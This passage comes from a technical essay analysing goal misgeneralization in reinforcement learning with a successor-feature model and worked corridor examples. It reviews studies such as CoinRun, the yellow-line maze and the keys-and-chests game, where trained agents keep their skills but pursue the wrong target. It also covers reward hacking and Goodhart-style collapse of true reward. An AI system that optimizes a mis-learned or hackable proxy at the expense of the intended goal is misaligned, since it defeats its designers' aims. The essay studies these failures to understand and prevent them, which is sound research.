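Subtracting one equation from the other gives (p_c − q)x = (p_e − q)y. If the coin and the end are reached equally often in the pretraining data, the agent values them equally, whatever b is. If the coin is reached twice as often as the end, and never at the same time, the agent values the coin half as much as the end. More generally, the rule assigns more value to whichever event was rarer in pretraining.

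Touati and Ollivier prove that multiplying B by any invertible matrix, with a matching change to F, leaves the policies and the estimated action values the same. Changing the units of the wall feature is one such multiplication, so the feature's scale doesn't affect either. Gradient descent from zero lacks this invariance, but it gives weights in the same direction as the forward-backward rule if the designers first rescale and mix the features so that Σ is the identity matrix. Touati and colleagues train several kinds of learned features so that Σ is roughly the identity.

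Among all the perfect fits, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, while the forward-backward rule finds the one with the smallest average squared reward over the pretraining data, up to an overall scale. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) justifies part of the usual approach by assuming a Gaussian prior over rewards. Such a prior may well be reasonable across many tasks, but it contains no information about whether these designers wanted the coin.

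For b = 2, the rules give the following results. The forward-backward rows have been rescaled so that coin and end together are worth 1:

| Rule | Weights | Coin alone | End alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gradient descent from (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Smallest sum of absolute weights | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
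| Forward-backward, coin and end equally common | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forward-backward, coin twice as common | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The example breaks one condition of the forward-backward rule. Touati and Ollivier require the labelled states to come from the same distribution as the pretraining data. If the designers had labelled the pretraining layouts, E[B r] would equal Σw*, and the rule would return the true weights. For labels from elsewhere, the same paper gives a correction that fits the reward by least squares on the labelled data and then converts the result with Σ. But the correction assumes that the labelled data have an invertible matrix, and the coin levels don't, so the only constraint on the weights is still w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

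### Why more levels of the same kind do not help

Another ten thousand levels with the coin at the end add ten thousand copies of an equation that the agent already has. Rupf and colleagues treat the penalty in the penalized regression as a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so the agent has a variance for its weights as well as an estimate. With b = 2, λ = 1 and reward noise of variance 1, the variance along the direction (1, 2) after n arrivals is 1/(1 + 5n). Along the undetermined direction (2, −1), the variance is still 1, as it was before the first label.

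After a thousand arrivals, the agent's estimate of the combined value of the coin and the end is almost exact, but its coin weight of about 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.9. An agent that stores only the estimated weights keeps no record of this uncertainty.

The error bounds of Touati and Ollivier separate the same two kinds of error. One bound covers the loss from estimating the task vector with a limited number of labels drawn from the pretraining distribution. Its sampling term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labels. Another covers the loss from a mistaken model of the reward, and its main term is the same as in the earlier bound for stand-in rewards. With weights of (0.2, 0.4), the agent misjudges the reward for the coin alone and for the end alone by 0.8 each. These errors stay the same however many arrivals it has seen.

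This also explains why varied training isn't enough. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on procedurally generated levels that required strategies that worked across many arrangements of obstacles, and they note that this diversity alone did not prevent goal misgeneralization. In the model, new obstacles can improve ψ, but they help determine w only if they change the ratio in which coin and wall register. Placing the coin somewhere else changes that ratio.

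In principle, a tiny change in the ratio would be enough to determine the weights. Suppose the wall registers at 1.9 in half of the levels and at 2.1 in the other half, with the coin still always at the end. The labels then give two equations, w₁ + 1.9w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2.1w₂ = 1, whose only solution is the true weights, (1, 0). Exact least squares on noiseless rewards would find them.

Gradient descent would find it too, but very slowly. Its speed along each direction is proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ], and here the larger eigenvalue is about 2,500 times the smaller one. The weights quickly get close to (0.2, 0.4), where the predicted rewards are 0.96 and 1.04, and then move slowly towards (1, 0). If the designers stop training once the error looks negligible, or if the rewards are noisy, the agent is left with wrong weights near (0.2, 0.4). So in practice a direction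 can be undetermined even when the matrix has an inverse.

### Two kinds of unidentifiability

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long dealt with a similar ambiguity. They observe an agent's behaviour, assume it is optimal, and try to infer its reward function, but many reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the causes of this ambiguity into two kinds.

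Representational unidentifiability covers differences between reward functions that no experiment can reveal. Doubling all of an agent's rewards, or adding the same constant to each, leaves its optimal policies unchanged in every environment. (Amin and Singh's environments never end, so the agent can't collect the added constant more times by prolonging an episode.) A reward function that is constant everywhere also falls in this category, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh consider the ambiguity of scale and constant superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They remove it by rescaling every non-constant reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and they prove that two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every environment if and only if they match after this rescaling.

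Experimental unidentifiability occurs when the observed behaviour fits two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in another environment. The observer can reduce it by watching the agent in more environments.

By this test, the ambiguity in the coin example is experimental. For the outcomes nothing, coin alone, end alone, and both, the true weights give rewards of (0, 1, 0, 1), and the weights fitted by gradient descent give (0, 0.2, 0.8, 1). Both lists already run from 0 to 1, and they differ, so the optimal behaviour for the two reward functions must differ in some environment. Weights of (2, 0) would give (0, 2, 0, 2), which rescales to the true list, so that ambiguity would be only representational. The same is true of the arbitrary overall scale of the forward-backward rule.

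Unlike an observer in inverse reinforcement learning, the agent in the coin example sees the rewards themselves. The labels of 0 and 1 rule out both (2, 0) and a constant reward, which removes the representational ambiguity but leaves the experimental ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh on inverse reinforcement learning and observe that a similar problem arises in ordinary reinforcement learning when features correlate with the reward in training but not elsewhere.

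Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of states and actions can remove the experimental ambiguity completely with a logarithmic number of well-chosen environments. If the experimenter must choose from a restricted set of environments, the most they can learn depends on what the set contains. If every level in the set has the coin at the end, they cannot distinguish a reward for reaching the coin from a reward for reaching the wall.

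## What does the agent do when the coin and the end of the level separate?

As long as the coin is at the end of the level, the fitted weights (0.2, 0.4) do no harm, because every route to one target is a route to the other. To expose the mistake, a designer needs a distinguishing level, where the intended target is separated from the one that accompanied it in training, so that reaching each gives a different reward. A corridor junction with the coin down one branch and the end of the level down the other is enough.

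### Choosing at the junction

In this example, the agent starts in a corridor with the coin 5 steps to its left and the end wall 10 steps to its right. The discount factor is 0.9, the wall registers as 2, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either target. The agent has two stored policies, "go left" and "go right", and its successor features for both are accurate.

If the agent goes left, it reaches the coin on the fifth step. The first step is not discounted, so the coin counts as 0.9⁴ = 0.656. If it goes right, it reaches the end on the tenth step, which counts as 0.9⁹ = 0.387, and the wall feature doubles this to 0.775.

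| Route | ψ | Value under ŵ = (0.2, 0.4) | Value under w* = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the coin | (0.656, 0) | 0.131 | 0.656 |
| Right, to the end | (0, 0.775) | 0.310 | 0 |

The agent values the coin at 0.131 and the end of the level at 0.310, so it goes right. After one step, the values are 0.118 and 0.344, and the gap keeps widening, so the agent never turns back. It takes the shortest route to the end and earns nothing, whereas going left would have earned 0.656.

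At the junction, the agent prefers the end by a wide margin. Even if it starts right next to the coin, with the end 14 steps away in the other direction, the coin is worth 0.2 and the end is worth 0.8 × 0.9¹³ = 0.203, so the agent walks the whole corridor to the end.

This behaviour meets Shah and colleagues' condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal. If the designers replace ŵ with (1, 0) and change nothing else, the same table gives 0.656 for left and 0 for right, so the agent fetches the coin. An agent that had stored only "go right" would behave identically at the junction under the fitted weights, but it would fail the condition because correct weights would not enable it to reach the coin.

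### How far will it go for the end?

The choice depends on the two distances. Let the coin be n steps away and the end m steps away. The coin alone is worth 1/(1 + b²) on arrival and the end alone b²/(1 + b²), where b is the value of the wall feature at the wall. The agent prefers the end if

b²γ^(m−1) > γ^(n−1).

Dividing both sides by γ^(n−1) leaves b²γ^(m−n) > 1. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln γ is negative, gives

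m − n < 2·ln b / ln(1/γ).

For b = 2 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.386/0.105, or about 13.2. The agent goes to the end unless the end is at least 14 steps farther away than the coin. For b = 1, the threshold is zero, and the agent goes to whichever target is nearer.

A small calculation shows how much the scale of one feature matters to a test. Suppose the designers draw both distances independently at random, from 1 to 20 steps, and count how often the agent picks the coin:

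| b | Extra steps it will walk to reach the end | Levels in which it picks the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −13.2 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 47.5%, with a tie in another 5% |
| 2 | 13.2 | 5% |
| 3 | 20.9 | 0% |

(A negative threshold means the end has to be that much nearer.) All four agents fit their reward labels perfectly. The designers could therefore read the first row as good generalization with a few lapses and the last as a complete failure, although the agents differ only in how strongly they register the wall.

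The same reasoning works for weights fitted by other rules. If the coin alone is worth x and the end alone y, both positive, the threshold is ln(y/x)/ln(1/γ). The forward-backward rule gives the coin and the end equal value if the pretraining data contains as many visits to one as to the other, so that agent takes the coin at the junction because it is nearer. If the data contains twice as many visits to the coin as to the end, the threshold is 6.6 steps, and the agent goes to the end because it is 5 steps farther than the coin, which is below the threshold. An agent that gives the coin zero or negative value has no threshold and goes to the end at any distance.

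A more short-sighted agent, one with a lower γ, won't walk as far. With γ = 0.99 the threshold for b = 2 is about 138 steps, while with γ = 0.5 it is exactly 2. At the junction, any γ below about 0.76 would send the agent to the coin. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) likewise found that short-sighted training reduced the harm from optimizing an imperfect reward in a large set of small simulated environments. But lowering γ makes distance matter more without correcting the weights, so it works at the junction only because the coin happens to be nearer.

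The predicted threshold could be tested on trained agents. In the closest existing experiment, Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each pair. Their model predicts the choice using only the objects' features, not their distances from the agent. In the successor-feature model, the same agent should switch targets as the distances change, and the switching point would show how much more it values one target than the other.

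The model makes a stranger prediction when the coin lies on the way to the end, which is that the agent may take a detour to avoid the coin its designers rewarded. Suppose b = 2, the coin is 5 steps ahead, and the end is 10 steps ahead in the same direction. Touching the coin stops the episode before the agent can reach the end, so the agent will go around the coin if the detour adds no more than 8 steps. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on the platform game showed no sign of this. They missed randomly placed coins less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would. Touching the coin stopped their episodes too, so weights of exactly (0.2, 0.4) describe those agents poorly in this respect.

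### The right weights with the wrong predictions

For contrast, give an agent the true weights (1, 0) and damage its predictions instead. What it does then depends on the damage.

In the simplest case, the agent doesn't recognize any route to the coin, so its predictions for the coin are zero everywhere. Every action then has a predicted value of zero, and the agent picks left or right at random at each step. By a standard result about random walks, it reaches the coin before the end in two thirds of its attempts, but it takes 50 steps on average to reach one or the other. Its expected discounted return is about 0.107.

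Inconsistent predictions can be worse. If the agent predicts at the junction that the coin is to the right, but predicts one cell further along that it is to the left, the agent moves back and forth between the two cells forever and earns nothing. These are capability failures, because both agents have the coin as their only goal but cannot find it efficiently.

The lost agent gets more reward than the skilled agent with the wrong weights, which gets exactly zero. The lost agent bumps into the coin fairly often because it wanders with no particular destination.

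Langosco and colleagues used a small grid world to check that their behavioural test can distinguish the two kinds of failure. They started with a policy that reaches a fixed goal from a fixed starting cell and considered several ways it might behave after a change. In one, the designers move the goal and the policy still goes reliably to the old location. In another, they move the starting cell and the policy, which has memorized a single path, acts at random off that path. The test assigned a probability of 0.9999 that the first policy was a goal-directed agent and 0.07 that the second was.

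But purposeful behaviour can also come from wrong predictions rather than wrong weights. Suppose an agent has the correct weights but has wrongly learned to predict that the coin is always at the end of the corridor. At the junction it walks right in a straight line and earns nothing, just as the agent with weights (0.2, 0.4) does. Giving both agents the correct weights would distinguish them, because only the agent with the wrong weights would change its behaviour. Designers can't run this test on an ordinary network, because it has no separate weight vector to replace.

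### Splitting the loss

How much of a bad result comes from poor skill and how much from the wrong goal? The model can answer with one line of algebra. Let ψ* be the successor features of the route that is best under the true weights, and ψ those of the route the agent actually takes. The agent's loss is the true value of the first minus the true value of the second:

loss = ψ*·w* − ψ·w* = (ψ* − ψ)·w*.

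Writing w* as ŵ + (w* − ŵ) splits this into two parts:

loss = (ψ* − ψ)·ŵ + (ψ* − ψ)·(w* − ŵ).

The first part is the skill term. It prices the difference between the two routes with the agent's own weights, so it measures how far the agent falls short by its own standard. The second part is the goal term, which prices the same difference with the error in the weights. (The earlier formula with ψ̂ split the error in the agent's *estimate* of a value. This one splits the reward that its behaviour costs.)

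At the junction, ψ* − ψ = (0.656, −0.775) and w* − ŵ = (0.8, −0.4). The skill term is 0.131 − 0.310 = −0.179, and the goal term is 0.525 + 0.310 = 0.835. The two terms add up to the loss of 0.656.

The skill term is negative because the agent's route scored higher under its own fitted weights than the ideal route would have. Whenever an agent finds the best available route for its fitted weights, no other route can score higher under them, so the skill term is zero or negative and the goal term is at least as large as the whole loss. A positive skill term proves that the agent missed a route that scores higher under its own weights, so its skill is at least partly at fault.

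In the training levels the coin and the end coincide, so every route yields a multiple of (1, b). The difference ψ* − ψ is then also a multiple of (1, b), and both weight vectors give (1, b) a value of exactly 1. The goal term is therefore zero, however wrong the weights are. If the agent takes 14 steps on a training level that it could finish in 10, it loses 0.9⁹ − 0.9¹³ = 0.133, all of it in the skill term. Practising on such levels can reduce the loss to zero, but the designers learn nothing about the goal term from watching the loss fall.

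The error in the weights, (0.8, −0.4), is 0.4 times the undetermined direction (2, −1). So the goal term depends on how far the weights have drifted along that direction and how much the available routes differ along it. The routes don't differ along it on a training level, but at the junction they differ by 2 × 0.656 + 0.775 = 2.087, and 0.4 times this is 0.835.

The same corridor gives the following results for four agents. "Lost" means wandering at random, as above.

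| Agent | ψ of its behaviour | Loss | Skill term | Goal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right weights, skilled | (0.656, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right weights, lost | (0.107, 0.021) | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0 |
| Wrong weights, lost | (0.107, 0.021) | 0.549 | 0.101 | 0.447 |
| Wrong weights, skilled | (0, 0.775) | 0.656 | −0.179 | 0.835 |

The two lost agents behave identically, but the split divides their losses differently between skill and goal. If the designers taught the first agent to find its way, it would recover its entire loss. The same training would gain the second agent 0.280 by its own standard, lowering its skill term from 0.101 to −0.179, but it would also raise its goal term by 0.388. On balance, the designers' loss would rise by 0.107.

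The sizes of the two terms depend on the scale of the weights, which the agent's behaviour doesn't determine. Doubling ŵ leaves every choice unchanged but doubles the skill term, and the goal term changes to compensate. The numbers in the table are comparable because the labels fix the scale, with coin and end together worth 1. Forward-backward weights have an arbitrary overall scale, so they would need the same rescaling first.

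Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal could use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one threatens only accidents. The junction example understates this risk because the worst the agent can do there is miss a coin. Suppose there is also lava on the right-hand route, three steps from the junction. As before, lava has a true weight of −5 and a fitted weight of zero, so the agent predicts it correctly and crosses it anyway. Its true return is now −5 × 0.9² = −4.05, and its loss rises from 0.656 to 4.706. The skill term is still −0.179, so the whole increase is in the goal term. A clumsier agent would also stumble into the lava sometimes, but not every time.

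### Does more skill make a wrong goal costlier?

Learning a second skill can lower the agent's true return at the junction, as it did for the hungry animal with the thirsty weights. If the agent has stored only "go left", it takes the coin and earns a true return of 0.656. If it also learns "go right", its return by its own standard rises from 0.131 to 0.310, but its true return falls to zero.

The second skill needn't be perfect to do this damage. Suppose "go right" reaches the end in a fraction p of attempts and otherwise gets stuck behind an obstacle, and the agent knows p. Going right is then worth 0.310p, which exceeds 0.131 once p is above 0.42. As the agent practises going right, the designers would see a perfect true return of 0.656 in this corridor until p reaches that level, and then a sudden drop to zero.

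Experiments with imperfect rewards show similar collapses. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) paired simulated environments with flawed reward functions in nine combinations. The researchers made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their networks, but also by changing the number of training steps and what the agents could see and do. More capable agents tended to earn more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In four of the nine pairs, the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively at some threshold of capability, and the true reward dropped sharply. The researchers infer that extrapolating from visible trends can't catch every such case. In those experiments, unlike in the corridor, the designers supplied the wrong reward, but the arithmetic is the same because the agent optimizes φ·ŵ wherever the weights came from.

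Better predictions can do as much harm as a new skill. If the agent underestimates ψ for the end by 60%, it values going right at 0.124 instead of 0.310. It values going left at 0.131, so it walks to the coin and earns 0.656. Any underestimate above 58% also sends it to the coin. The prediction error cancels out the error in the goal, so an outsider would conclude that the agent had learned the right goal. Correcting the prediction would then send the agent to the end.

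The corridor is a worked example of the remark in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* about better transition models and biased reward models. The paper infers that methods which normally improve generalization may have no effect, or do harm, when the goal is wrong. The corridor supports these claims about what can happen, but not the stronger claim that better predictions always make a wrong goal more harmful.

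In a counterexample, the end is 20 steps away and the coin is still 5 steps away. The end is now 15 steps farther than the coin, which is beyond the threshold, so an agent with accurate predictions takes the coin even with the wrong weights. If the agent wrongly believes that the end is still 10 steps away, it values going right at 0.310, walks to the end and gets no reward. Correcting the prediction lowers that value to 0.108, so the agent takes the coin and its true return rises to 0.656.

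*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related point about agents that propose targets to themselves and then estimate whether they can reach them. Such an agent may favour a bad target because of a false belief about what is feasible. Removing the false belief reduces capability failures, since judging whether a target is within reach is part of the agent's competence. It also reduces goal misgeneralization, because the agent is less likely to choose the bad target. In the corridor, this argument applies to overestimates of ψ for the wrong target. Correcting an underestimate would make the agent more likely to choose that target.

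### Why the true return can rise first and then fall

So far the agent has switched between complete skills. Ordinary training improves a policy gradually, and the corridor can show what happens then too.

The possible pairs of expected features for policies starting at the junction fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0) for never arriving anywhere, (0.656, 0) for going straight to the coin, and (0, 0.775) for going straight to the end. The lost agent's pair is (0.107, 0.021), which is inside the triangle. Suppose training moves this pair in whatever direction raises ψ·ŵ fastest. Inside the triangle that direction is (1, 2), so both numbers grow at first as the agent gets better at getting anywhere. Its true return, the first number, climbs from 0.107 to about 0.305, where the pair reaches the edge of the triangle. From then on, the second number can rise only if the first falls. Training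 moves the pair along the edge towards (0, 0.775), and the true return falls to zero.

Karwowski and colleagues give this explanation for Goodhart's law, the informal rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use the discounted frequency of every state and action instead of a few features. In that space, too, the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and the return is the dot product of the frequencies and the rewards. They show that if the angle between the true and the imperfect reward is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the shape, the first stretch of steepest ascent on the imperfect reward must raise the true return. The path has to turn each time it hits a side, and the true return may then start to fall. In the corridor, the angle between (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.4) is about 63 degrees.

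They also measured how often the fall occurs. They generated grid-world, cliff, tree and random environments, drew pairs of reward functions at random, and optimized blends of the two while scoring the agent on the first. The true return rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, so the fall isn't inevitable. The figure doesn't apply to the coin, because their imperfect rewards were random blends, whereas ŵ differs from w* along the direction that training did not constrain.

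Whether a mistake in the weights can do harm depends on what the agent is able to do. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. If the agent can only go left or stand still, w* and ŵ both rank going left higher, so the pair is unhackable. Adding "go right" makes the pair hackable, because ŵ ranks going right above going left and w* ranks them the other way round.

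Their two main theorems show when there is anything between these cases. For any finite set of policies that don't all visit the same states equally often, they prove that every reward function has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies somewhat differently without being constant. Some mistakes in the reward are therefore harmless for an agent with a finite set of skills. But if the set contains every way of mixing actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value.

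The proof uses the same linearity that makes successor features work. Return is linear in visit counts, so each reward defines a direction in the space of visit counts. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. An agent that can make any small change can therefore raise its fitted return while lowering its true return.

This is a very demanding standard of safety. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a definition under which only the true reward, up to rescaling, counts as unhackable clearly too restrictive, and asks for a threshold of true reward below which an outcome counts as hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. A reversal between two policies that the agent would never choose does no harm. The junction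 also counts as a failure on the looser standard if the threshold is set at the 0.107 that the lost agent earns, because the skilled agent earns 0.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a much more general version of this comparison. They consider an agent that knows its environment and maximizes an imperfect reward defined on outcomes. Under their conditions, an agent that acts without information does little harm, and catastrophe comes from competence. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a highly capable one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal. To avoid catastrophe at full capability, the designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

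Their main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one gives no information about another. In the coin example, by contrast, two weights determine the reward of every outcome, and a single well-placed label would correct both. They extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but leave richer kinds of generalization as an open question. The extreme conclusion therefore depends on an assumption that the successor-feature model drops by design, although the basic comparison between incompetence and misdirected competence holds in both settings.

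Marklund and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers supply, an agent that optimizes some imperfect reward to some limited degree will do better than an uninformed agent, provided that uninformed policies differ somewhat in how good they really are. The gradual training in the corridor follows the same pattern, as the true return rises from 0.107 at the start to 0.305 partway through and then falls to zero at the end.

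### When skill still helps

A new or improved skill helps the designers if the behaviour it leads to scores higher under both the agent's weights, ŵ, and the designers' weights, w*. If Δψ is the change in the features the agent collects, the agent adopts the change when Δψ·ŵ is positive, and the designers gain when Δψ·w* is positive. On the training levels the two products are equal, so every improvement the agent adopts also helps the designers.

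They agree in some distinguishing levels as well. If the coin stands in a narrow corridor on the only route to the end, the agent can't avoid it, and an agent that is better at jumping over obstacles will collect it sooner. If the end is so far away that the agent prefers the coin, learning to reach the coin in 5 steps instead of 8 raises the true return from 0.478 to 0.656. This is true even if the agent's weights are wrong, as long as they happen to put the right target first.

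At the original junction, by contrast, the agent would still choose the end however good it became at reaching the coin. Even if it found a shortcut that put the coin one step away, it would value the coin at 0.2 and the end at 0.310.

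## Do trained agents keep their skills and head for the wrong target?

Trained neural networks often behave like the agent at the junction, using intact skills to reach the wrong target. Nobody built successor features into these networks, so the results can show whether their behaviour matches the model, but not whether the same mechanism produces it.

### The coin that moved

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations in adapted games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-like games in which a program generates every level. Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels.

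In the platform game CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles and is rewarded only for getting the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin from its usual place beside the end wall, the agent still avoided the hazards and reached the end, usually without the coin.

An agent that runs through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also measured how often it would hit an invisible one. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Averaged over ten training runs, their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the standard way did 3.63% better than a baseline that ignores the coin. The paper suggests that the agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

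If these agents have anything like reward weights, the coin's weight must be close to zero. For b = 2, that rules out the gradient-descent weights of (0.2, 0.4) and favours (0, 0.5), which make the end worth 1 and the coin worth nothing. Alternatively, the networks may never have learned to recognize a coin. In that case, φ would have no coin feature for a correct weight to multiply.

### How many misplaced coins does it take?

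Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Agents trained with just 2% of these levels went for the coin far more often in the test, and raising the percentage helped further.

The two-feature model predicts an effect like this. Suppose b = 2 and the agent has settled on weights of (0.2, 0.4). When it reaches a coin away from the wall, φ = (1, 0), so it predicts a reward of 0.2 but receives 1. With a step size of 0.1, each such coin removes 8% of the remaining error in the weights, provided that enough ordinary levels come in between to restore the fit on those levels. After fifty misplaced coins, the weight on the coin is about 0.99. Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, far more than fifty.

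The position of the misplaced coins may matter less than one would expect. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also collected coins everywhere else. The error was harder to correct in a maze task, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner. In the test, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they varied the cheese's position within a square region at the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In the model, when the region is small, "reached the cheese" and "reached the corner" differ only slightly, so gradient descent corrects the weights slowly.

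In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how large the share of distinguishing levels must be for the failure to disappear. They built three small maze tasks and varied the share in each from 0.001% to 10%. In the first task, the cheese was usually in a corner, and ordinary training on the mixture produced agents that went to the corner until the share reached about 10%. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored highly when measured against the wrong target, so they had kept their skills.

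These thresholds are hard to reconcile with the model. If every misplaced coin removes a fixed fraction of the error, any positive share of misplaced coins should eventually be enough. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained much longer on the dish task, the agents became only slightly more robust.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason why a small share of distinguishing levels can fail to correct the target. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that always pursues the wrong target, because that policy loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, for an average loss of at most ε. The theorem shows that training could stop at such a policy, not that it will find one. The paper mainly studies training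 methods that seek out distinguishing levels. The agent in the successor-feature model fits its weights to individual rewards, whereas the paper's agents adjusted their policies to raise their return, which gives rare levels less influence.

### The yellow line

The ambiguity between coin and wall is partly about position. Langosco and colleagues removed this factor by rewarding an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. In the test, they replaced it with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes in which it had to cross the red line to get there). The training target was always both yellow and a line, so the rewards did not favor either feature, and choosing the gem is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

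Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and found a more arbitrary cause for this behaviour than a preference for colour over shape. They first noticed that when the game shrank its image for the agent, the line vanished about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a smaller maze without this defect and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

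Most of these agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line, while others kept choosing the gem. Most agents navigated well whichever object they preferred.

The colour channel an agent relies on explains much of this behaviour, but not all of it. Images encode yellow as a mixture of red and green, which reach the network as separate channels. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line through the green channel will be drawn to a green line, and one that uses the red channel will prefer the gem. On a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Their preference between these two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line.

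The model can account for such accidents. A seed can change the starting weights and how strongly a network registers each feature, and both affect the fitted weights without affecting how well those weights predict the rewards. But in the coin example the designers had chosen the features, whereas here an important feature was "bright in the green channel", which few designers would have thought to list.

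Finding rare outcomes takes many training runs. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found exactly one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Brown and Young later studied object preferences in agents trained on two goals in sequence.

### Keys that open nothing

In another game, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

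They describe this as a learned goal of collecting keys. The successor-feature model gives a different diagnosis. During training, the agent gets no reward for picking up a key and a reward for opening a chest. If the two features are "picked up a key" and "opened a chest", they occur separately in the labelled data, and regression gives the correct weights, (0, 1). The error is in ψ, the agent's prediction of future features. When chests are plentiful, an extra key leads to an extra open chest. If the agent carries that prediction over to levels with too few chests, it will overestimate how many chests it will open by collecting keys, and replacing its weights with the true ones will change nothing.

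Shah and colleagues report a similar case in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains a point for collecting an apple and loses one for colliding with a monster, and a shield destroys the monster that hits it. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields instead of apples, although shields had never earned it any points. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved correctly. Again, the rewards determine the weight on shields, and a false prediction that shields will still prevent collisions would explain the behaviour.

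A network could still have learned to value keys or shields for their own sake, since nothing forces it to separate predictions from weights. But the same outward behavior, purposeful pursuit of the wrong thing, also occurs in tasks where the error would be in the predictions ψ under the successor-feature model. Goal misgeneralization as these researchers define it is therefore broader than misfitted weights w.

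### A test for purposeful paths

An observer can easily see purpose where there is none. To guard against this, Langosco and colleagues use a behavioural test that compares whether a goal-directed agent or a device better explains a path.

They tried the test on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. Under the first hypothesis, the agent is trying to reach one particular cell, but makes some proportion of its moves at random. The calculation averages over all the possible target cells and over all proportions from 0 to 1. Under the second, a rule chooses each move according to what is directly ahead (an empty cell, a wall, the start or the goal), again with some random moves. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a more probable path:

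| Path | Pursuing a reward | Device | Probability that the agent is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, agent reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, agent goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, agent wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goal and start vary, agent always reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the difference of 15.9 means the path is about eight million times more probable if the agent is pursuing a reward. In the third row, the agent moves at random unless it crosses a route it has memorized, and the device hypothesis fits its path slightly better.

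The test gives the second and fourth rows the same score, so only the low reward identifies the second as goal misgeneralization. The test also cannot distinguish wrong weights from wrong predictions, since either can make an agent walk purposefully to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so it provides little direct evidence about the video-game agents.

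*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a definition of intention that comes closer to isolating the weights. The test is whether an agent would change its behaviour if it were guaranteed to get the coin anyway. The standard CoinRun agent would carry on to the end of the level, so by this definition it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places would behave differently, so it did intend to. In principle, an agent with correct weights and a false belief about the coin's location would also change course if it recognized the guarantee.

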